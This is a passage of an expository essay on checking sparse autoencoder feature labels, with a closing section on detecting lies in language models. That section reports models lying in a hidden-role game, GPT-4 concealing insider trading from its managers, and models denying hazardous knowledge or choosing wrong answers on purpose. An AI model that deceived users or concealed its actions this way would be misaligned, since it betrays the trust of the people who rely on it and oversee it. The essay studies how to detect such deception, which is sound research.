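The contrast between the rows cancels the effects of noun order and passive voice. Passives are longer, but each row contains one, so length cancels too. The events should be ones that either person could plausibly cause. If one of the nouns were "ball" and the verb were "kicked", who did what would be clear from common sense alone.

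These sentences come from *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which compared the states of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon at the full stop for 94 such events. In every model, a sentence's state was more similar to that of its reversal ("The author saved the lawyer.") than to that of its own passive, which has the same meaning. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive to be more similar. Most of the difference between two states at the full stop can therefore come from grammar, so a role swap should be judged by whether the particular feature changes, not by how similar the whole states are.

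Denning and colleagues also point out that word order and the word "by" are enough to work out who did what in such a simple set. For a second experiment, they wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical structures, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man." No single shortcut of this kind works for all of them. They found little evidence that the models' hidden units represented who did what.

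Dawlah and colleagues got a very different result with newer and larger models. They used four kinds of construction and three pairs of nouns, such as doctor and nurse. A linear probe on the state at the last token identified a noun's role with at least 97.5% accuracy in all three models when it had been trained on the same pair of nouns. On a pair it hadn't been trained on, accuracy fell to about 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

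They attribute the fall below chance to the test's setup. One possible problem is that "the doctor is the agent" has no clear equivalent for a driver and a passenger, because nothing determines which of them corresponds to the doctor. A labeller can avoid this by testing a property that carries over to new nouns, such as whether the person in authority is the one being deceived. In any case, 98% accuracy on familiar words did not predict accuracy on new ones.

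### Recombined facts and reported speech

The city sentences depend on facts the model learned in training, so truth always goes along with some familiar association. A labeller can avoid this by stating the facts in the text. Chalmers describes probes that read from a model's state whether it connects a particular name with a particular country, as in *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)*. A set for testing a feature could begin with either of these sentences:

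> Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru.
>
> Greg lives in Peru and Ana lives in Italy.

Both openings continue with "Greg's home is in Italy." The two texts contain the same words, but the last sentence agrees with the first opening and contradicts the second. Ending with "Peru" instead reverses this, so neither the opening nor the last country alone predicts whether the last sentence is true. Half the openings should mention Ana first, because otherwise the distance between "Italy" and the final full stop differs between the two versions. The last sentence also avoids the phrase "Greg lives in", so that a feature for repeated phrases has less to respond to. The facts can also contradict a stereotype. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) uses a text in which the CEO is female, whereas a model relying on association would connect "CEO" with "male".

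Reported speech separates a claim from a person's position on it. "The mayor claims that the bridge is safe" and "The mayor denies that the bridge is safe" contain the same clause about the bridge but attribute opposite views to the mayor. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" reverses the mayor's view in each sentence, so neither "claims" nor "safe" alone predicts the mayor's view.

The same method works for the city set, using sentences such as "Ana claims Paris is in France." and "Ana denies Paris is in France." Each of the eight sentences now contains a claim that is true or false, and a speaker who is right or wrong about it. A feature that responds to false claims wherever they occur would be equally active whether Ana claims or denies that Paris is in Japan, while a feature that responds to people being wrong would be active only when she claims it. The label "false statements" fits both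 features, but they would respond very differently to a news report about a rumour.

Reporting verbs can carry connotations, such as doubt for "claims" or an accusation for "denies". These effects cancel if they simply add to the activation, but it would be safer to repeat the test with "confirms" and "disputes". A 2025 study by Schouten and colleagues, cited by Poulis and colleagues, gives some reason to expect the surrounding text to matter. In that study, adding a premise before a statement could change whether a probe classified the statement as true.

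### One final sentence and four kinds of speaker

To vary intent, the preceding text can change what the speaker knows while the last sentence stays the same. In this example, a bridge is either sound or cracked, and an engineer judges its condition rightly or wrongly. The text always ends with "She told the residents: The bridge is safe."

| The bridge was | The engineer judged it | So she believes it is | Her statement is |
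|---|---|---|---|
| sound | rightly | sound | sincere and true |
| cracked | wrongly | sound | an honest mistake |
| cracked | rightly | cracked | a lie |
| sound | wrongly | cracked | meant to deceive, but true |

The fourth case is easy to forget, but without it no statement is both insincere and true. "Sound", "cracked", "rightly" and "wrongly" each occur in one sincere case and one insincere case, so the effects of single words cancel when the labeller compares sincere with insincere statements. The effects of word pairs remain, because "cracked" and "rightly" appear together only when the speaker is lying. A second version ending in "The bridge is unsafe." fixes this, since the same two words then describe a sincere speaker. The example uses a colon instead of quotation marks because some tokenizers combine a full stop and a closing quotation mark into one token.

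This set can't test truth in the same way, because the words "sound" and "cracked" directly predict whether a sentence is true. Testing truth requires a separate set, such as the city sentences.

Bürger and colleagues used contexts like these with less control over the words. They had a model reply in 26 role-play scenarios, each with and without a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent is asked about insects in a house that either has termites or doesn't. Their truth-based classifier separated 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with about 94% accuracy. But the model wrote the replies, so the lies and truthful replies differed in wording as well as situation.

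Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, placed true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user had asked for false statements, so the researchers counted the true ones as lies. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe that tracked plain truth and ignored the instruction should have ranked these statements backwards and scored near 0, so the instruction seems to have disrupted the probes instead of just reversing the right answer. A probe trained on all the types of statement together did well, so the information was still present. A feature that passes a test on bare statements might therefore behave differently in a conversation.

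Changing the context also affects many features that have nothing to do with the speaker. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) made small changes to 1,000 prompts and recorded features at an unchanged target token. In all 27 SAEs they tested, changes to the surrounding context or format had a stronger recurring effect than edits to punctuation or single words. A difference in a feature between one lying context and one sincere context is therefore very weak evidence. Some contexts should differ only in details unrelated to the speaker's honesty, such as the weather or the engineer's name, to show how much the feature changes when honesty stays the same.

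### Changing the words and keeping the claim

Crossed sets show whether a feature changes when the claim does, and paraphrases show whether it stays the same when only the words change. "France is now home to Paris." and "France is not home to Paris." make the same claims as two of the city sentences but reverse the names and replace "in" with "home to". Bürger and colleagues translated statements into German, which changes nearly every word. Their classifier, trained only on English, was just a few percentage points less accurate on the translations.

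Requiring the same activation for every wording would be too strict. Denning and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms, turning "The lawyer saved the author" into "The attorney rescued the writer", and this changed the models' states more than reversing the roles did. A feature could easily activate at 4 on true sentences in one wording and at 2 in another. The labeller should calculate the truth contrast within each wording and check that it stays well above zero in every one.

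A test set needs new claims as well as paraphrases. *Social Priors* (2026) applies the method of Bürger and colleagues to models trained to accept one of four descriptions of the world and reject the other three. Its main test used one claim per description in five wordings, so, as the paper notes, the held-out sentences had new wordings but no new claims. It therefore added nine separate facts for each description. It also negated the original claims, which should lower a model's score for the description it accepts and raise its scores for the other three.

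If a feature passes with new wordings and new cities but fails on chemistry and animals, its natural label would be something like "true statements about where places are". That label is narrower than "true statements" but still describes what the sentence says, so these failures would not make the feature a token detector.

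## Deciding whether the label or the feature is at fault

When a token label leaves something out, either the label or the feature may be at fault. "Full stops" is a poor label for the falsehood feature, and a better explainer could improve it. But if a feature is active on every full stop, that label describes it fully, and a label about claims would be worse. The labeller can usually tell these cases apart by considering the results from ordinary text, crossed sets and paraphrases together.

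### Four verdicts

| Verdict | Ordinary text with the token | Crossed sets | New wordings and topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token label is correct | active on nearly every occurrence | no difference between claims | follows the token |
| The label misses sentence content | active on some occurrences | active on one kind of claim in nearly every set | follows the claim |
| The feature has mixed uses | active on most occurrences, at very different strengths | stronger on one kind of claim, but rarely inactive on the other | follows both |
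| The content is spread over many features | active on a few occurrences | passes some sets and fails others | follows the claim on a few topics |

A feature can also be active on only some occurrences of a token even though its activation doesn't differ between claims. The label is then probably missing a condition about the nearby wording, as with the feature for "stop" after "don't", and needs a word added.

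A feature with mixed uses might activate at 2 on every full stop and at 6 on those after false statements. The label "full stops, more strongly after false statements" would describe it, but either half alone would mislead. A feature can also activate on either a word or a meaning alone. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained SAEs on text that implied a class of animal without naming it, then compared the 32 features most active on each class word with the 32 most often active on the text that implied the class. The two lists shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. A labeller who saw only excerpts containing "reptile" could easily mistake a shared feature for a detector of that word.

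The fourth verdict needs an extra test. The labeller can train one simple classifier on the model's whole state at the full stop and another on the SAE's reconstruction of that state. If both separate true from false statements on new topics but no single feature does, the content is spread over several features. If only the first classifier works, the SAE has lost the content.

Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such spreading. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* compares the features of SAEs trained on states at the full stop with known concepts, such as "actor" as the subject. Ordinary SAEs reconstructed the states well, but their features matched the concepts less closely than those of SAEs trained with an extra reward for matching.

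### How much evidence to ask for

For a token label, 200 occurrences of the token from different documents are a reasonable sample. If the feature is active on all 200, the true share of exceptions is probably below 1.5%, since a higher share would produce at least one exception about 95% of the time. The falsehood feature would be active on about ten of the 200.

For sentence content, the number of crossed sets matters more than the number of sentences, because the eight sentences in a set share most of their words. Twenty sets on at least four topics would be a good start. A feature whose activations were in random order would pass one set in 70, so three passes out of 20 would be unlikely to be luck, but they wouldn't justify the label "false statements". A reasonable minimum for that label is 16 passes, which puts the feature's true pass rate between about 58% and 92%. The pattern of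 failures also matters. If all four failed sets were about chemistry, the label should exclude chemistry.

The activations should also be large compared with the feature's strong activations in ordinary text. A feature that reaches 40 in ordinary text but only 0.3 on the false test sentences may rank them correctly while mainly responding to something the test doesn't contain. Half the feature's activation on a typical strongly activating excerpt is a sensible target, though any exact cutoff is a judgement.

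### Features that really are token detectors

Many token labels should pass these tests. An appendix to *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 features from one layer of a public SAE that activate specifically on "the", besides one mentioned earlier in the paper. These features were found by searching their labels, so they could differ in ways the labels omit, like the five full-stop features in SmolLM2. But they seem more likely to differ in the neighbouring words than in what the sentence claims, because it is hard to think of 16 different kinds of claim that would all show up on "the".

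*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) treats features that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants as a separate class. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, these features form a sharp, separate cluster. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 17.2% of ordinary features represent a high-level concept, which also suggests that a labeller should expect many token detectors.

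### Why a sparsity penalty can favour a cue

George Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect token detectors in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They split the model's state on reasoning text into two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The first part is a stable cue, such as the word "wait", with its own direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ and strength $a$. The second part is everything that varies when people express the same reasoning in different ways. It has strength $b$ and is represented by $\mathbf{g}$, a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to each other and to $\mathbf{v}_1$.

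The dictionary $W$ is perfect, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions. The SAE chooses the activations $\mathbf{z}$ that minimise

$$\|\mathbf{h} - W\mathbf{z}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation. Because the directions are at right angles, we can solve for each feature's activation separately. The best solution sets components of $\mathbf{h}$ smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero and shrinks the rest by $\lambda/2$.

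The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once and keeps the rest. The varying part may be just as large in total, but each of its components has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so when $k$ is large almost all of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem bounds the expected squared size of what survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{z}_{2:k}\|_2^2 \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

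For example, when $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 64% of its squared size however many other directions there are. The varying part keeps about 50% if it is spread over 4 directions, about 1% over 100, and less than 0.01% over 400.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations. With $K = 10$ and 1,000 varying directions, such an SAE preserves at most about 17% of the varying part on average.

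However, the theorem concerns the number of directions, and it applies to meaning only if meaning has no stable direction. In this model, $\mathbf{g}$ averages to zero, so the cue is the only thing that all expressions of the reasoning have in common. That may be realistic for reasoning, which is varied, but it is less plausible for truth, because Marks and Tegmark, and Bürger and colleagues, found directions that separate true from false statements across topics. If falsehood adds the same vector to the state at every full stop, a single direction can represent it, and the penalty favours keeping that direction.

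The theorem also assumes a fixed, perfect dictionary, but a real SAE learns its dictionary during training. The theorem is meant to motivate the paper's experiments, not to fully explain how SAEs behave.

### Injecting the cue

Ma and colleagues tested features that other researchers might have called reasoning features. They ran the models on 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 general web texts, each cut to 64 tokens, and took each feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations: 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, six with other models, and two with a different ranking method. (One configuration yielded only 78 candidates.)

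For each candidate feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly on reasoning text and inserted a few of them into 500 non-reasoning texts. They usually inserted three single tokens, but also tried pairs and triples of adjacent tokens. They tried eight methods and classified each feature by the one with the largest effect.

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active in the 14 main configurations, and between 43% and 96% did across all 22. These figures include small effects, so the table below totals the main results by effect size. Its third column is calculated for an extreme case, a feature that is never active on the original texts and is equally strong whenever injection activates it. If injection activates it in a share $p$ of the texts, then $d = \sqrt{2p/(1-p)}$.

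| Class | Cohen's $d$ | Share of injected texts that must activate the feature | Candidates, of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | 24% | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 11% | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2% | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | none | 364 (26%) |

A feature could therefore count as weakly token-driven even if the injected tokens failed to activate it in 98% of the texts. Even in the top class, the tokens could fail in three quarters of the texts. Real features are often somewhat active on the original texts, so the table shows only how little the thresholds guarantee. A labeller would learn more from the share of injected texts in which the feature reaches its usual strength.

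The paper reports activation strengths for one of its 14 main configurations, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, which had the most context-dependent features. Injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few very strong activations probably account for much of the apparent match.

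The results also depend heavily on the model. In the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of candidates in any configuration were in the top class, compared with up to 66% in Gemma 3 4B.

If a token reliably activates a feature, the token can be enough in that kind of text. Context may still matter in other text, and other words may also activate the feature. For example, the "reptile" feature would activate whenever someone inserted the word "reptile", but it would also activate on descriptions of reptiles that never use the word.

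Injection can also change a text's meaning. Suppose the text is "The museum is open every day except Monday," which is true. Inserting a full stop after "every day" creates the false sentence "The museum is open every day." The falsehood feature should now be active, but the test would count this as evidence that the feature responds to full stops.

### Paraphrases that silenced the rest

Ma and colleagues then took 248 of the context-dependent features and used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. In each round, Gemini wrote five non-reasoning texts intended to activate the feature, and five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning texts, intended not to activate it. A non-reasoning text counted as a success if its activation reached half the feature's maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase did if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The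 search stopped after three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds.

Gemini classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Meeting the stopping rule would be weak evidence against a feature on its own, because even a good feature that missed one paraphrase in ten would probably miss at least three out of 50. But the median search took only two rounds, or ten paraphrases, and such a feature would miss at least three of those only about 7% of the time. Many of the candidates must have missed paraphrases much more often than one time in ten.

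Some of the published paraphrases change more than the wording, though. In one excerpt, the writer thinks through which areas of AI have seen recent progress, but what appears to be the paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The deliberation is gone, so a feature for deliberation should be inactive on the paraphrase. No feature passed in any configuration, so we also can't tell from the results how often the procedure would reject a feature that did track reasoning.

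A feature that doesn't qualify as a reasoning feature isn't necessarily a token detector. One of the rejected features was active on instructions for reaching a ruined temple and for crossing a mountain pass. Gemini described it as a sentence pattern that expresses the steps needed to reach a goal. This doesn't meet the researchers' strict definition of reasoning, but it captures far more of the text's meaning than the label "the word 'first'" would. To choose between the two labels, one could compare the feature's activation on "First, cross the river" and "She came first in the race", then test it on a sequence of steps written without "first", "then" or "need".

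Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some features may combine cues with aspects of reasoning (the third verdict) and that reasoning may be spread over many features (the fourth). Their experiments don't rule out either possibility.

### Features that miss suitable text

Puri and colleagues' clarity test, in which a language model writes new text from the label, can fail because the label is wrong or because the feature activates unreliably. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates these two causes by leaving out the label. GPT-4.1-mini received 15 excerpts that activated a feature and wrote ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

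In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, meaning they missed at least half of the similar texts, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or lower. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. Similarly, a general falsehood feature might miss false statements about chemistry because a narrower feature covers them, so the content would be spread over many features.

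If a feature is active on text written from its excerpts but not on text written from its label, the label is probably wrong. If it is inactive on both, the feature may activate inconsistently, or the writer may have missed the condition that activates it.

The falsehood feature shows how the second possibility could arise. Given "Paris is the capital of Italy." and similar excerpts, GPT-4.1-mini might fail to notice that they are all false and write "Madrid is the capital of Spain." The feature would be inactive on this true sentence and seem insensitive. Tian and colleagues took 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature and asked human judges to compare them with that feature's excerpts. The judges rated 79% of the texts indistinguishable from the excerpts, but judges who didn't check the facts could also fail to notice that a feature's excerpts are all false.

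The method also excludes many of the features that need the most context. Each excerpt had only ten tokens on either side of the activation, which is enough for the false statement about Paris but not for the one about the last ferry. The researchers dropped features that were inactive on more than 10% of their own shortened excerpts. This filter and a minimum frequency requirement together removed 79% of the features sampled from the largest dictionaries.

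### Changing the feature

The tests so far show what activates a feature, but not whether the model uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that finding out whether the model uses it requires changing the feature and measuring what happens. Building a good classifier of false statements from the feature wouldn't be enough. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that usefulness in a classifier doesn't establish what the original model computes.

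The two kinds of evidence can conflict. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), removing the feature most strongly associated with a behaviour barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd was a much smaller edit, but it raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

To test the falsehood feature, the labeller could use a prompt like Marks and Tegmark's, ending in "Paris is the capital of Italy. This statement is:", and compare the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. The next step is to remove the feature's contribution at the full stop:

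$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - z_i \mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction. If the model uses the feature to judge the claim, the model's answer should move towards TRUE. On a true statement the feature is already inactive, so the labeller should instead add $\mathbf{w}_i$ at a typical strength and check whether the answer moves towards FALSE.

A second measurement checks how the model handles the token itself. After a full stop, most of the probability should go to tokens that can begin a new sentence, and the edit should not change this.

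| Judgement of the claim | Handling of the full stop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| moves as predicted | unchanged | the model uses the feature as information about the claim |
| unchanged | changes | the feature helps the model process the token |
| changes | changes | mixed uses, or too strong an edit |
| unchanged | unchanged | other features compensate, or this task doesn't use the feature |

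The last result doesn't refute a label that describes what activates the feature, because the edit tests only the feature's effects. The result may also be specific to one SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* finds that removing a single-token feature can destroy a model's handling of the token with one family of SAEs, while the same base model recovers almost immediately with another family.

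The eight city sentences can also help here. Adding a falsehood feature to "Paris is not in Japan." should move the answer towards FALSE. Adding a feature for mismatched names could move it towards TRUE if the model combines the mismatch with "not" at a later stage.

Edits need to be small. When Ma and colleagues separately added each of three candidate features to Gemma 3 12B at twice its maximum activation, the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so the first two edits probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

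The labeller should also edit an unrelated feature for comparison. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) matched each feature they removed with another that was active at the same token and had a direction vector of the same length to within 5%. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a toy model to compare the change in the intended output with the average change in all the others. It is also worth trying both signs when steering. In one case in that paper, steering in the wrong direction had exactly zero effect because the output stage cut off negative values.

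Measuring the model's answer directly is better than inferring the effect from features in a later layer. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), removing one feature changed which later features an SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of SAEs. Many unselected features are so close to the cutoff that a tiny change can switch them on.

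### Features that steer attention

Some features have a job that no list of tokens or claims would describe. Liu and Deng looked for such features in the weights of the SAE and the language model, without using any text. They compared each feature's directions with the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, to see which tokens it recognises and which it makes more likely. They also calculated how the feature would affect the queries and keys in the next attention layer:

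$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}_i$ is what feature $i$ adds to a token's query, $\mathbf{k}_j$ is what feature $j$ adds to a token's key, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of these vectors. A large $s_{ij}$ means a token with feature $i$ tends to attend to an earlier token with feature $j$.

In the two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features made a coherent group of tokens more likely, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". For Gemma 2 9B, this share ranged from 50% with lenient thresholds to 10% with strict ones. In most layers of both models, features without such a group tended to affect attention more strongly.

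The researchers called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one attention head, it would direct over 95% of its attention to ten other features. By this definition, 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B were query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. A rarer type, the key hub, attracts a lot of attention from at least ten other features.

Removing these features from real runs had the predicted effects. Removing the typical query specialist changed its head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its matched feature did, depending on the layer. For the typical key hub, the ratio ranged from 9 to 37. The hubs' absolute effect was small, averaging about 0.001 of a later token's attention.

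These experiments measured attention and token predictions, not judgements of claims, but they suggest how the causal check on the falsehood feature could go wrong. A feature active on every full stop could be a key hub that helps later tokens attend to the ends of sentences. The label "full stops" would correctly describe when it is active. Removing the feature could still change the model's judgement of "Paris is the capital of Italy.", because later tokens would have more trouble retrieving what other features store at the full stop. Running the check on true statements as well would help distinguish a hub from a falsehood feature. Removing a hub should make the model less certain about both true and false statements, and adding more of it to a true statement shouldn't push the answer towards FALSE.

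## Testing labels about truth, lying and intent

The tests so far start with a feature and check whether its label is right. Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying starts with a property instead and has to find features for it among thousands or millions. The quickest way is to search the labels for words such as "deception".

A search of feature labels misses any feature whose label names only a token. For example, a search for "false" would not return the imagined falsehood feature if its label were "full stops". The search can also return features that respond to talk about lying rather than to lying itself. Because lies rarely mention lying, a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" might be active on reviews of spy novels but inactive when the model tells a lie.

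### Lying to win a game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, searched feature labels to find features that might be active during a lie. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams. In their version, the fascists win if the other players elect the hidden Fascist Leader president. The model received a made-up transcript of the first five rounds and joined in the sixth as the Fascist Leader, just after two other players had asked which party it belonged to. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them and the new president could pardon offenders. The model could admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

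All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, so the rates are rough, but Grok 3 had the lowest, with two lies in ten trials. The researchers prompted the models to play "ruthlessly to win", and they acknowledge that their results therefore don't show whether models lie spontaneously. That matters less for testing labels, which only requires cases where a model's statement contradicts information in its prompt.

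DeLeeuw and colleagues took their labels from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched for terms such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. An appendix describes two of these features as "consistently flagged", which is hard to reconcile with the main text unless it means that the search kept returning them. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. But the game is about secret roles, so that feature might have been just as active if the model had told the truth.

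The researchers also tried examples from an earlier study in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its insider trading from its managers. In those examples Gemma was reading another model's lie, so a feature for Gemma's own lying would not be expected to be active.

The game would be a better test with honest speakers for comparison. "I am a Liberal" is a lie only if the speaker isn't one, so the same two sentences can serve as both lies and honest statements:

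| The model's role | "I am a Liberal." | "I am a Fascist." |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | honest | lie |
| Fascist Leader | lie | honest |

Each role and each sentence appears in one lie and one honest statement. A feature for lying should be active on both lies and inactive on both honest statements, while a feature for party politics might be active on all four.

One of the game's variants, in which the teams were called Truthers and Liars, came close to this by accident. Claude 3.7 Sonnet truthfully said that it was aligned with the Liars, while Qwen2.5-72B, which was leading the Truthers, falsely said, "I am a Liar". A feature for the word "liar" should be active on both speeches, and a feature for lying only on the second. The two models have different features, but a labeller could put one model in both roles.

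### Turning deception features up and down

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop the lies by adjusting features in Llama 3.3 70B. They used a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company, that lets a user set a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (as strong as possible). They called the teams snails and slugs this time, to keep politics out of the test. They picked more than 100 features by hand, with labels about topics such as deception, scheming and identity.

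None of the deception features stopped the lying when turned all the way down. The model, which led the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. It lied with the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1. By comparison, adjusting a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

Much of this is what one would expect even if the labels were right, so it is weaker evidence against them than it looks. If Llama's deception features were as inactive during the game as Gemma's, turning them down could not have changed the answer. Turning them up could hardly have increased the lying, because the researchers put Llama 3.3 70B in a group of models that already lied in 90% to 100% of trials.

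A more informative test is to turn a feature up when the model would otherwise be honest. The researchers report that only one feature, labeled "people falling for deception or trickery", induced lying in this test. This is one of three exceptions listed in an appendix. In another, suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented lying but made the text much less coherent. The researchers note that the model may use the same features to lie and to play the game at all, in which case removing its ability to lie would also damage its ability to play.

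The third exception, which matters most for token labels, involved a feature labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations". At maximum strength, it made the model produce guilt-laden admissions that read like public apologies. A search for "deception" would not have returned this feature. Its label mostly describes function words, but its effect suggests a connection with speech in which people admit fault. This is a single observation, and pushing any feature to its maximum can produce strange text, so it's a reason to test the feature on new sentences rather than to relabel it.

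The researchers describe their steering results as preliminary. Steering also doesn't show whether the feature was active during the lie, or on which token, and a labeller needs to know this most. Recording the activations first would show which features are worth suppressing.

### Bad labels or a bad dictionary?

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that their labels might be inaccurate, or that the SAE might not have separate features for strategic deception, to explain their results. Another possible explanation is that the labels are accurate but the searcher has misread them. For example, "deception and betrayal" could accurately describe a feature that responds to stories about betrayal.

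One can test whether the dictionary is at fault by ignoring the labels and checking whether the features together separate lies from honest statements. The researchers did something similar with 149 prompts about insider trading. They compared average feature activations for responses that carried out the trade with those for refusals, and the two groups formed visibly separate clusters.

However, the groups also differed in wording. In the SAE that had labels, the features with the largest differences included "quantity fields in structured data", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", as one would expect if one group contained stock orders and the other didn't. Carrying out an illegal trade also isn't a lie. So the clusters don't show that the dictionary contains features for deception.

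### A lie detector built from keywords

Searching for features by label can also work well, at least by one measure. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) took SAEs that EleutherAI had already labelled and selected 1,598 features whose labels matched a list of keywords related to deception. They then trained a simple classifier on each feature's maximum, minimum and mean activation in a response, which makes 4,794 numbers per response.

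Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each gives the model some facts and a question, with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, the facts include a glitch that made an app recommend unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the glitch and the deceptive one denies it.

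With 3,250 labelled examples, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.903, so it gave a random lie a higher score than a random truthful answer about 90% of the time. A classifier trained on the model's state at the last token, without any SAE, reached 0.993.

The keyword list was very broad, so the labels it selected may not have identified features for lying. It included "Trust", "Evidence", "Valid", "Juggle" and "Twist". Some entries, such as "Integrit", were incomplete words, so the search presumably matched parts of words. If it matched entries anywhere in a word, "lying" would also have selected labels containing "applying" or "underlying".

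Wording could explain much of the accuracy too. Language models wrote the answers, and in many of the published examples the truthful answer admits bad news while the lie is reassuring. Cundy and Gleave note that words such as "unfortunately" are common in the truthful answers. A classifier given thousands of numbers about each response could use tone to tell many of the lies from the truthful answers.

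To check what the labels contributed, one could train the same classifier on 1,598 features chosen at random, or on features whose labels mention food. If these did about as well, the labels would have added little. Another test could keep the answer the same and change the facts. "No, there haven't been any unusual incidents recently" is a lie if the facts include the glitch and true if they don't. A classifier that relied on tone would give the answer the same score in both cases.

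### What the SAE keeps and what an ordinary probe finds

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared SAE features with a model's full state more directly. They trained probes on 1,000 DolusChat examples and tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models. Each probe received either Gemma 2 27B's state at layer 31 or the 131,072 SAE features computed from that state.

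They also estimated how well a probe could do if it had seen the same kind of lie in training. They added a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained a new probe on half of each test set. The table gives the AUROC for the simplest type of probe and for this upper estimate.

| Kind of lie | Trained on DolusChat, full state | Trained on DolusChat, SAE | Trained on the same kind, full state | Trained on the same kind, SAE |
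|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

In the last two columns, the SAE features do about as well as the full state. Moustafa and colleagues tested only one layer and ran no significance tests, but the SAE seems to have kept most of what a probe could use. This makes it less likely that the Secret Agenda features failed because an SAE had discarded the information, although the models and SAEs were different. A probe can combine all the features, so the information could still be spread over many of them.

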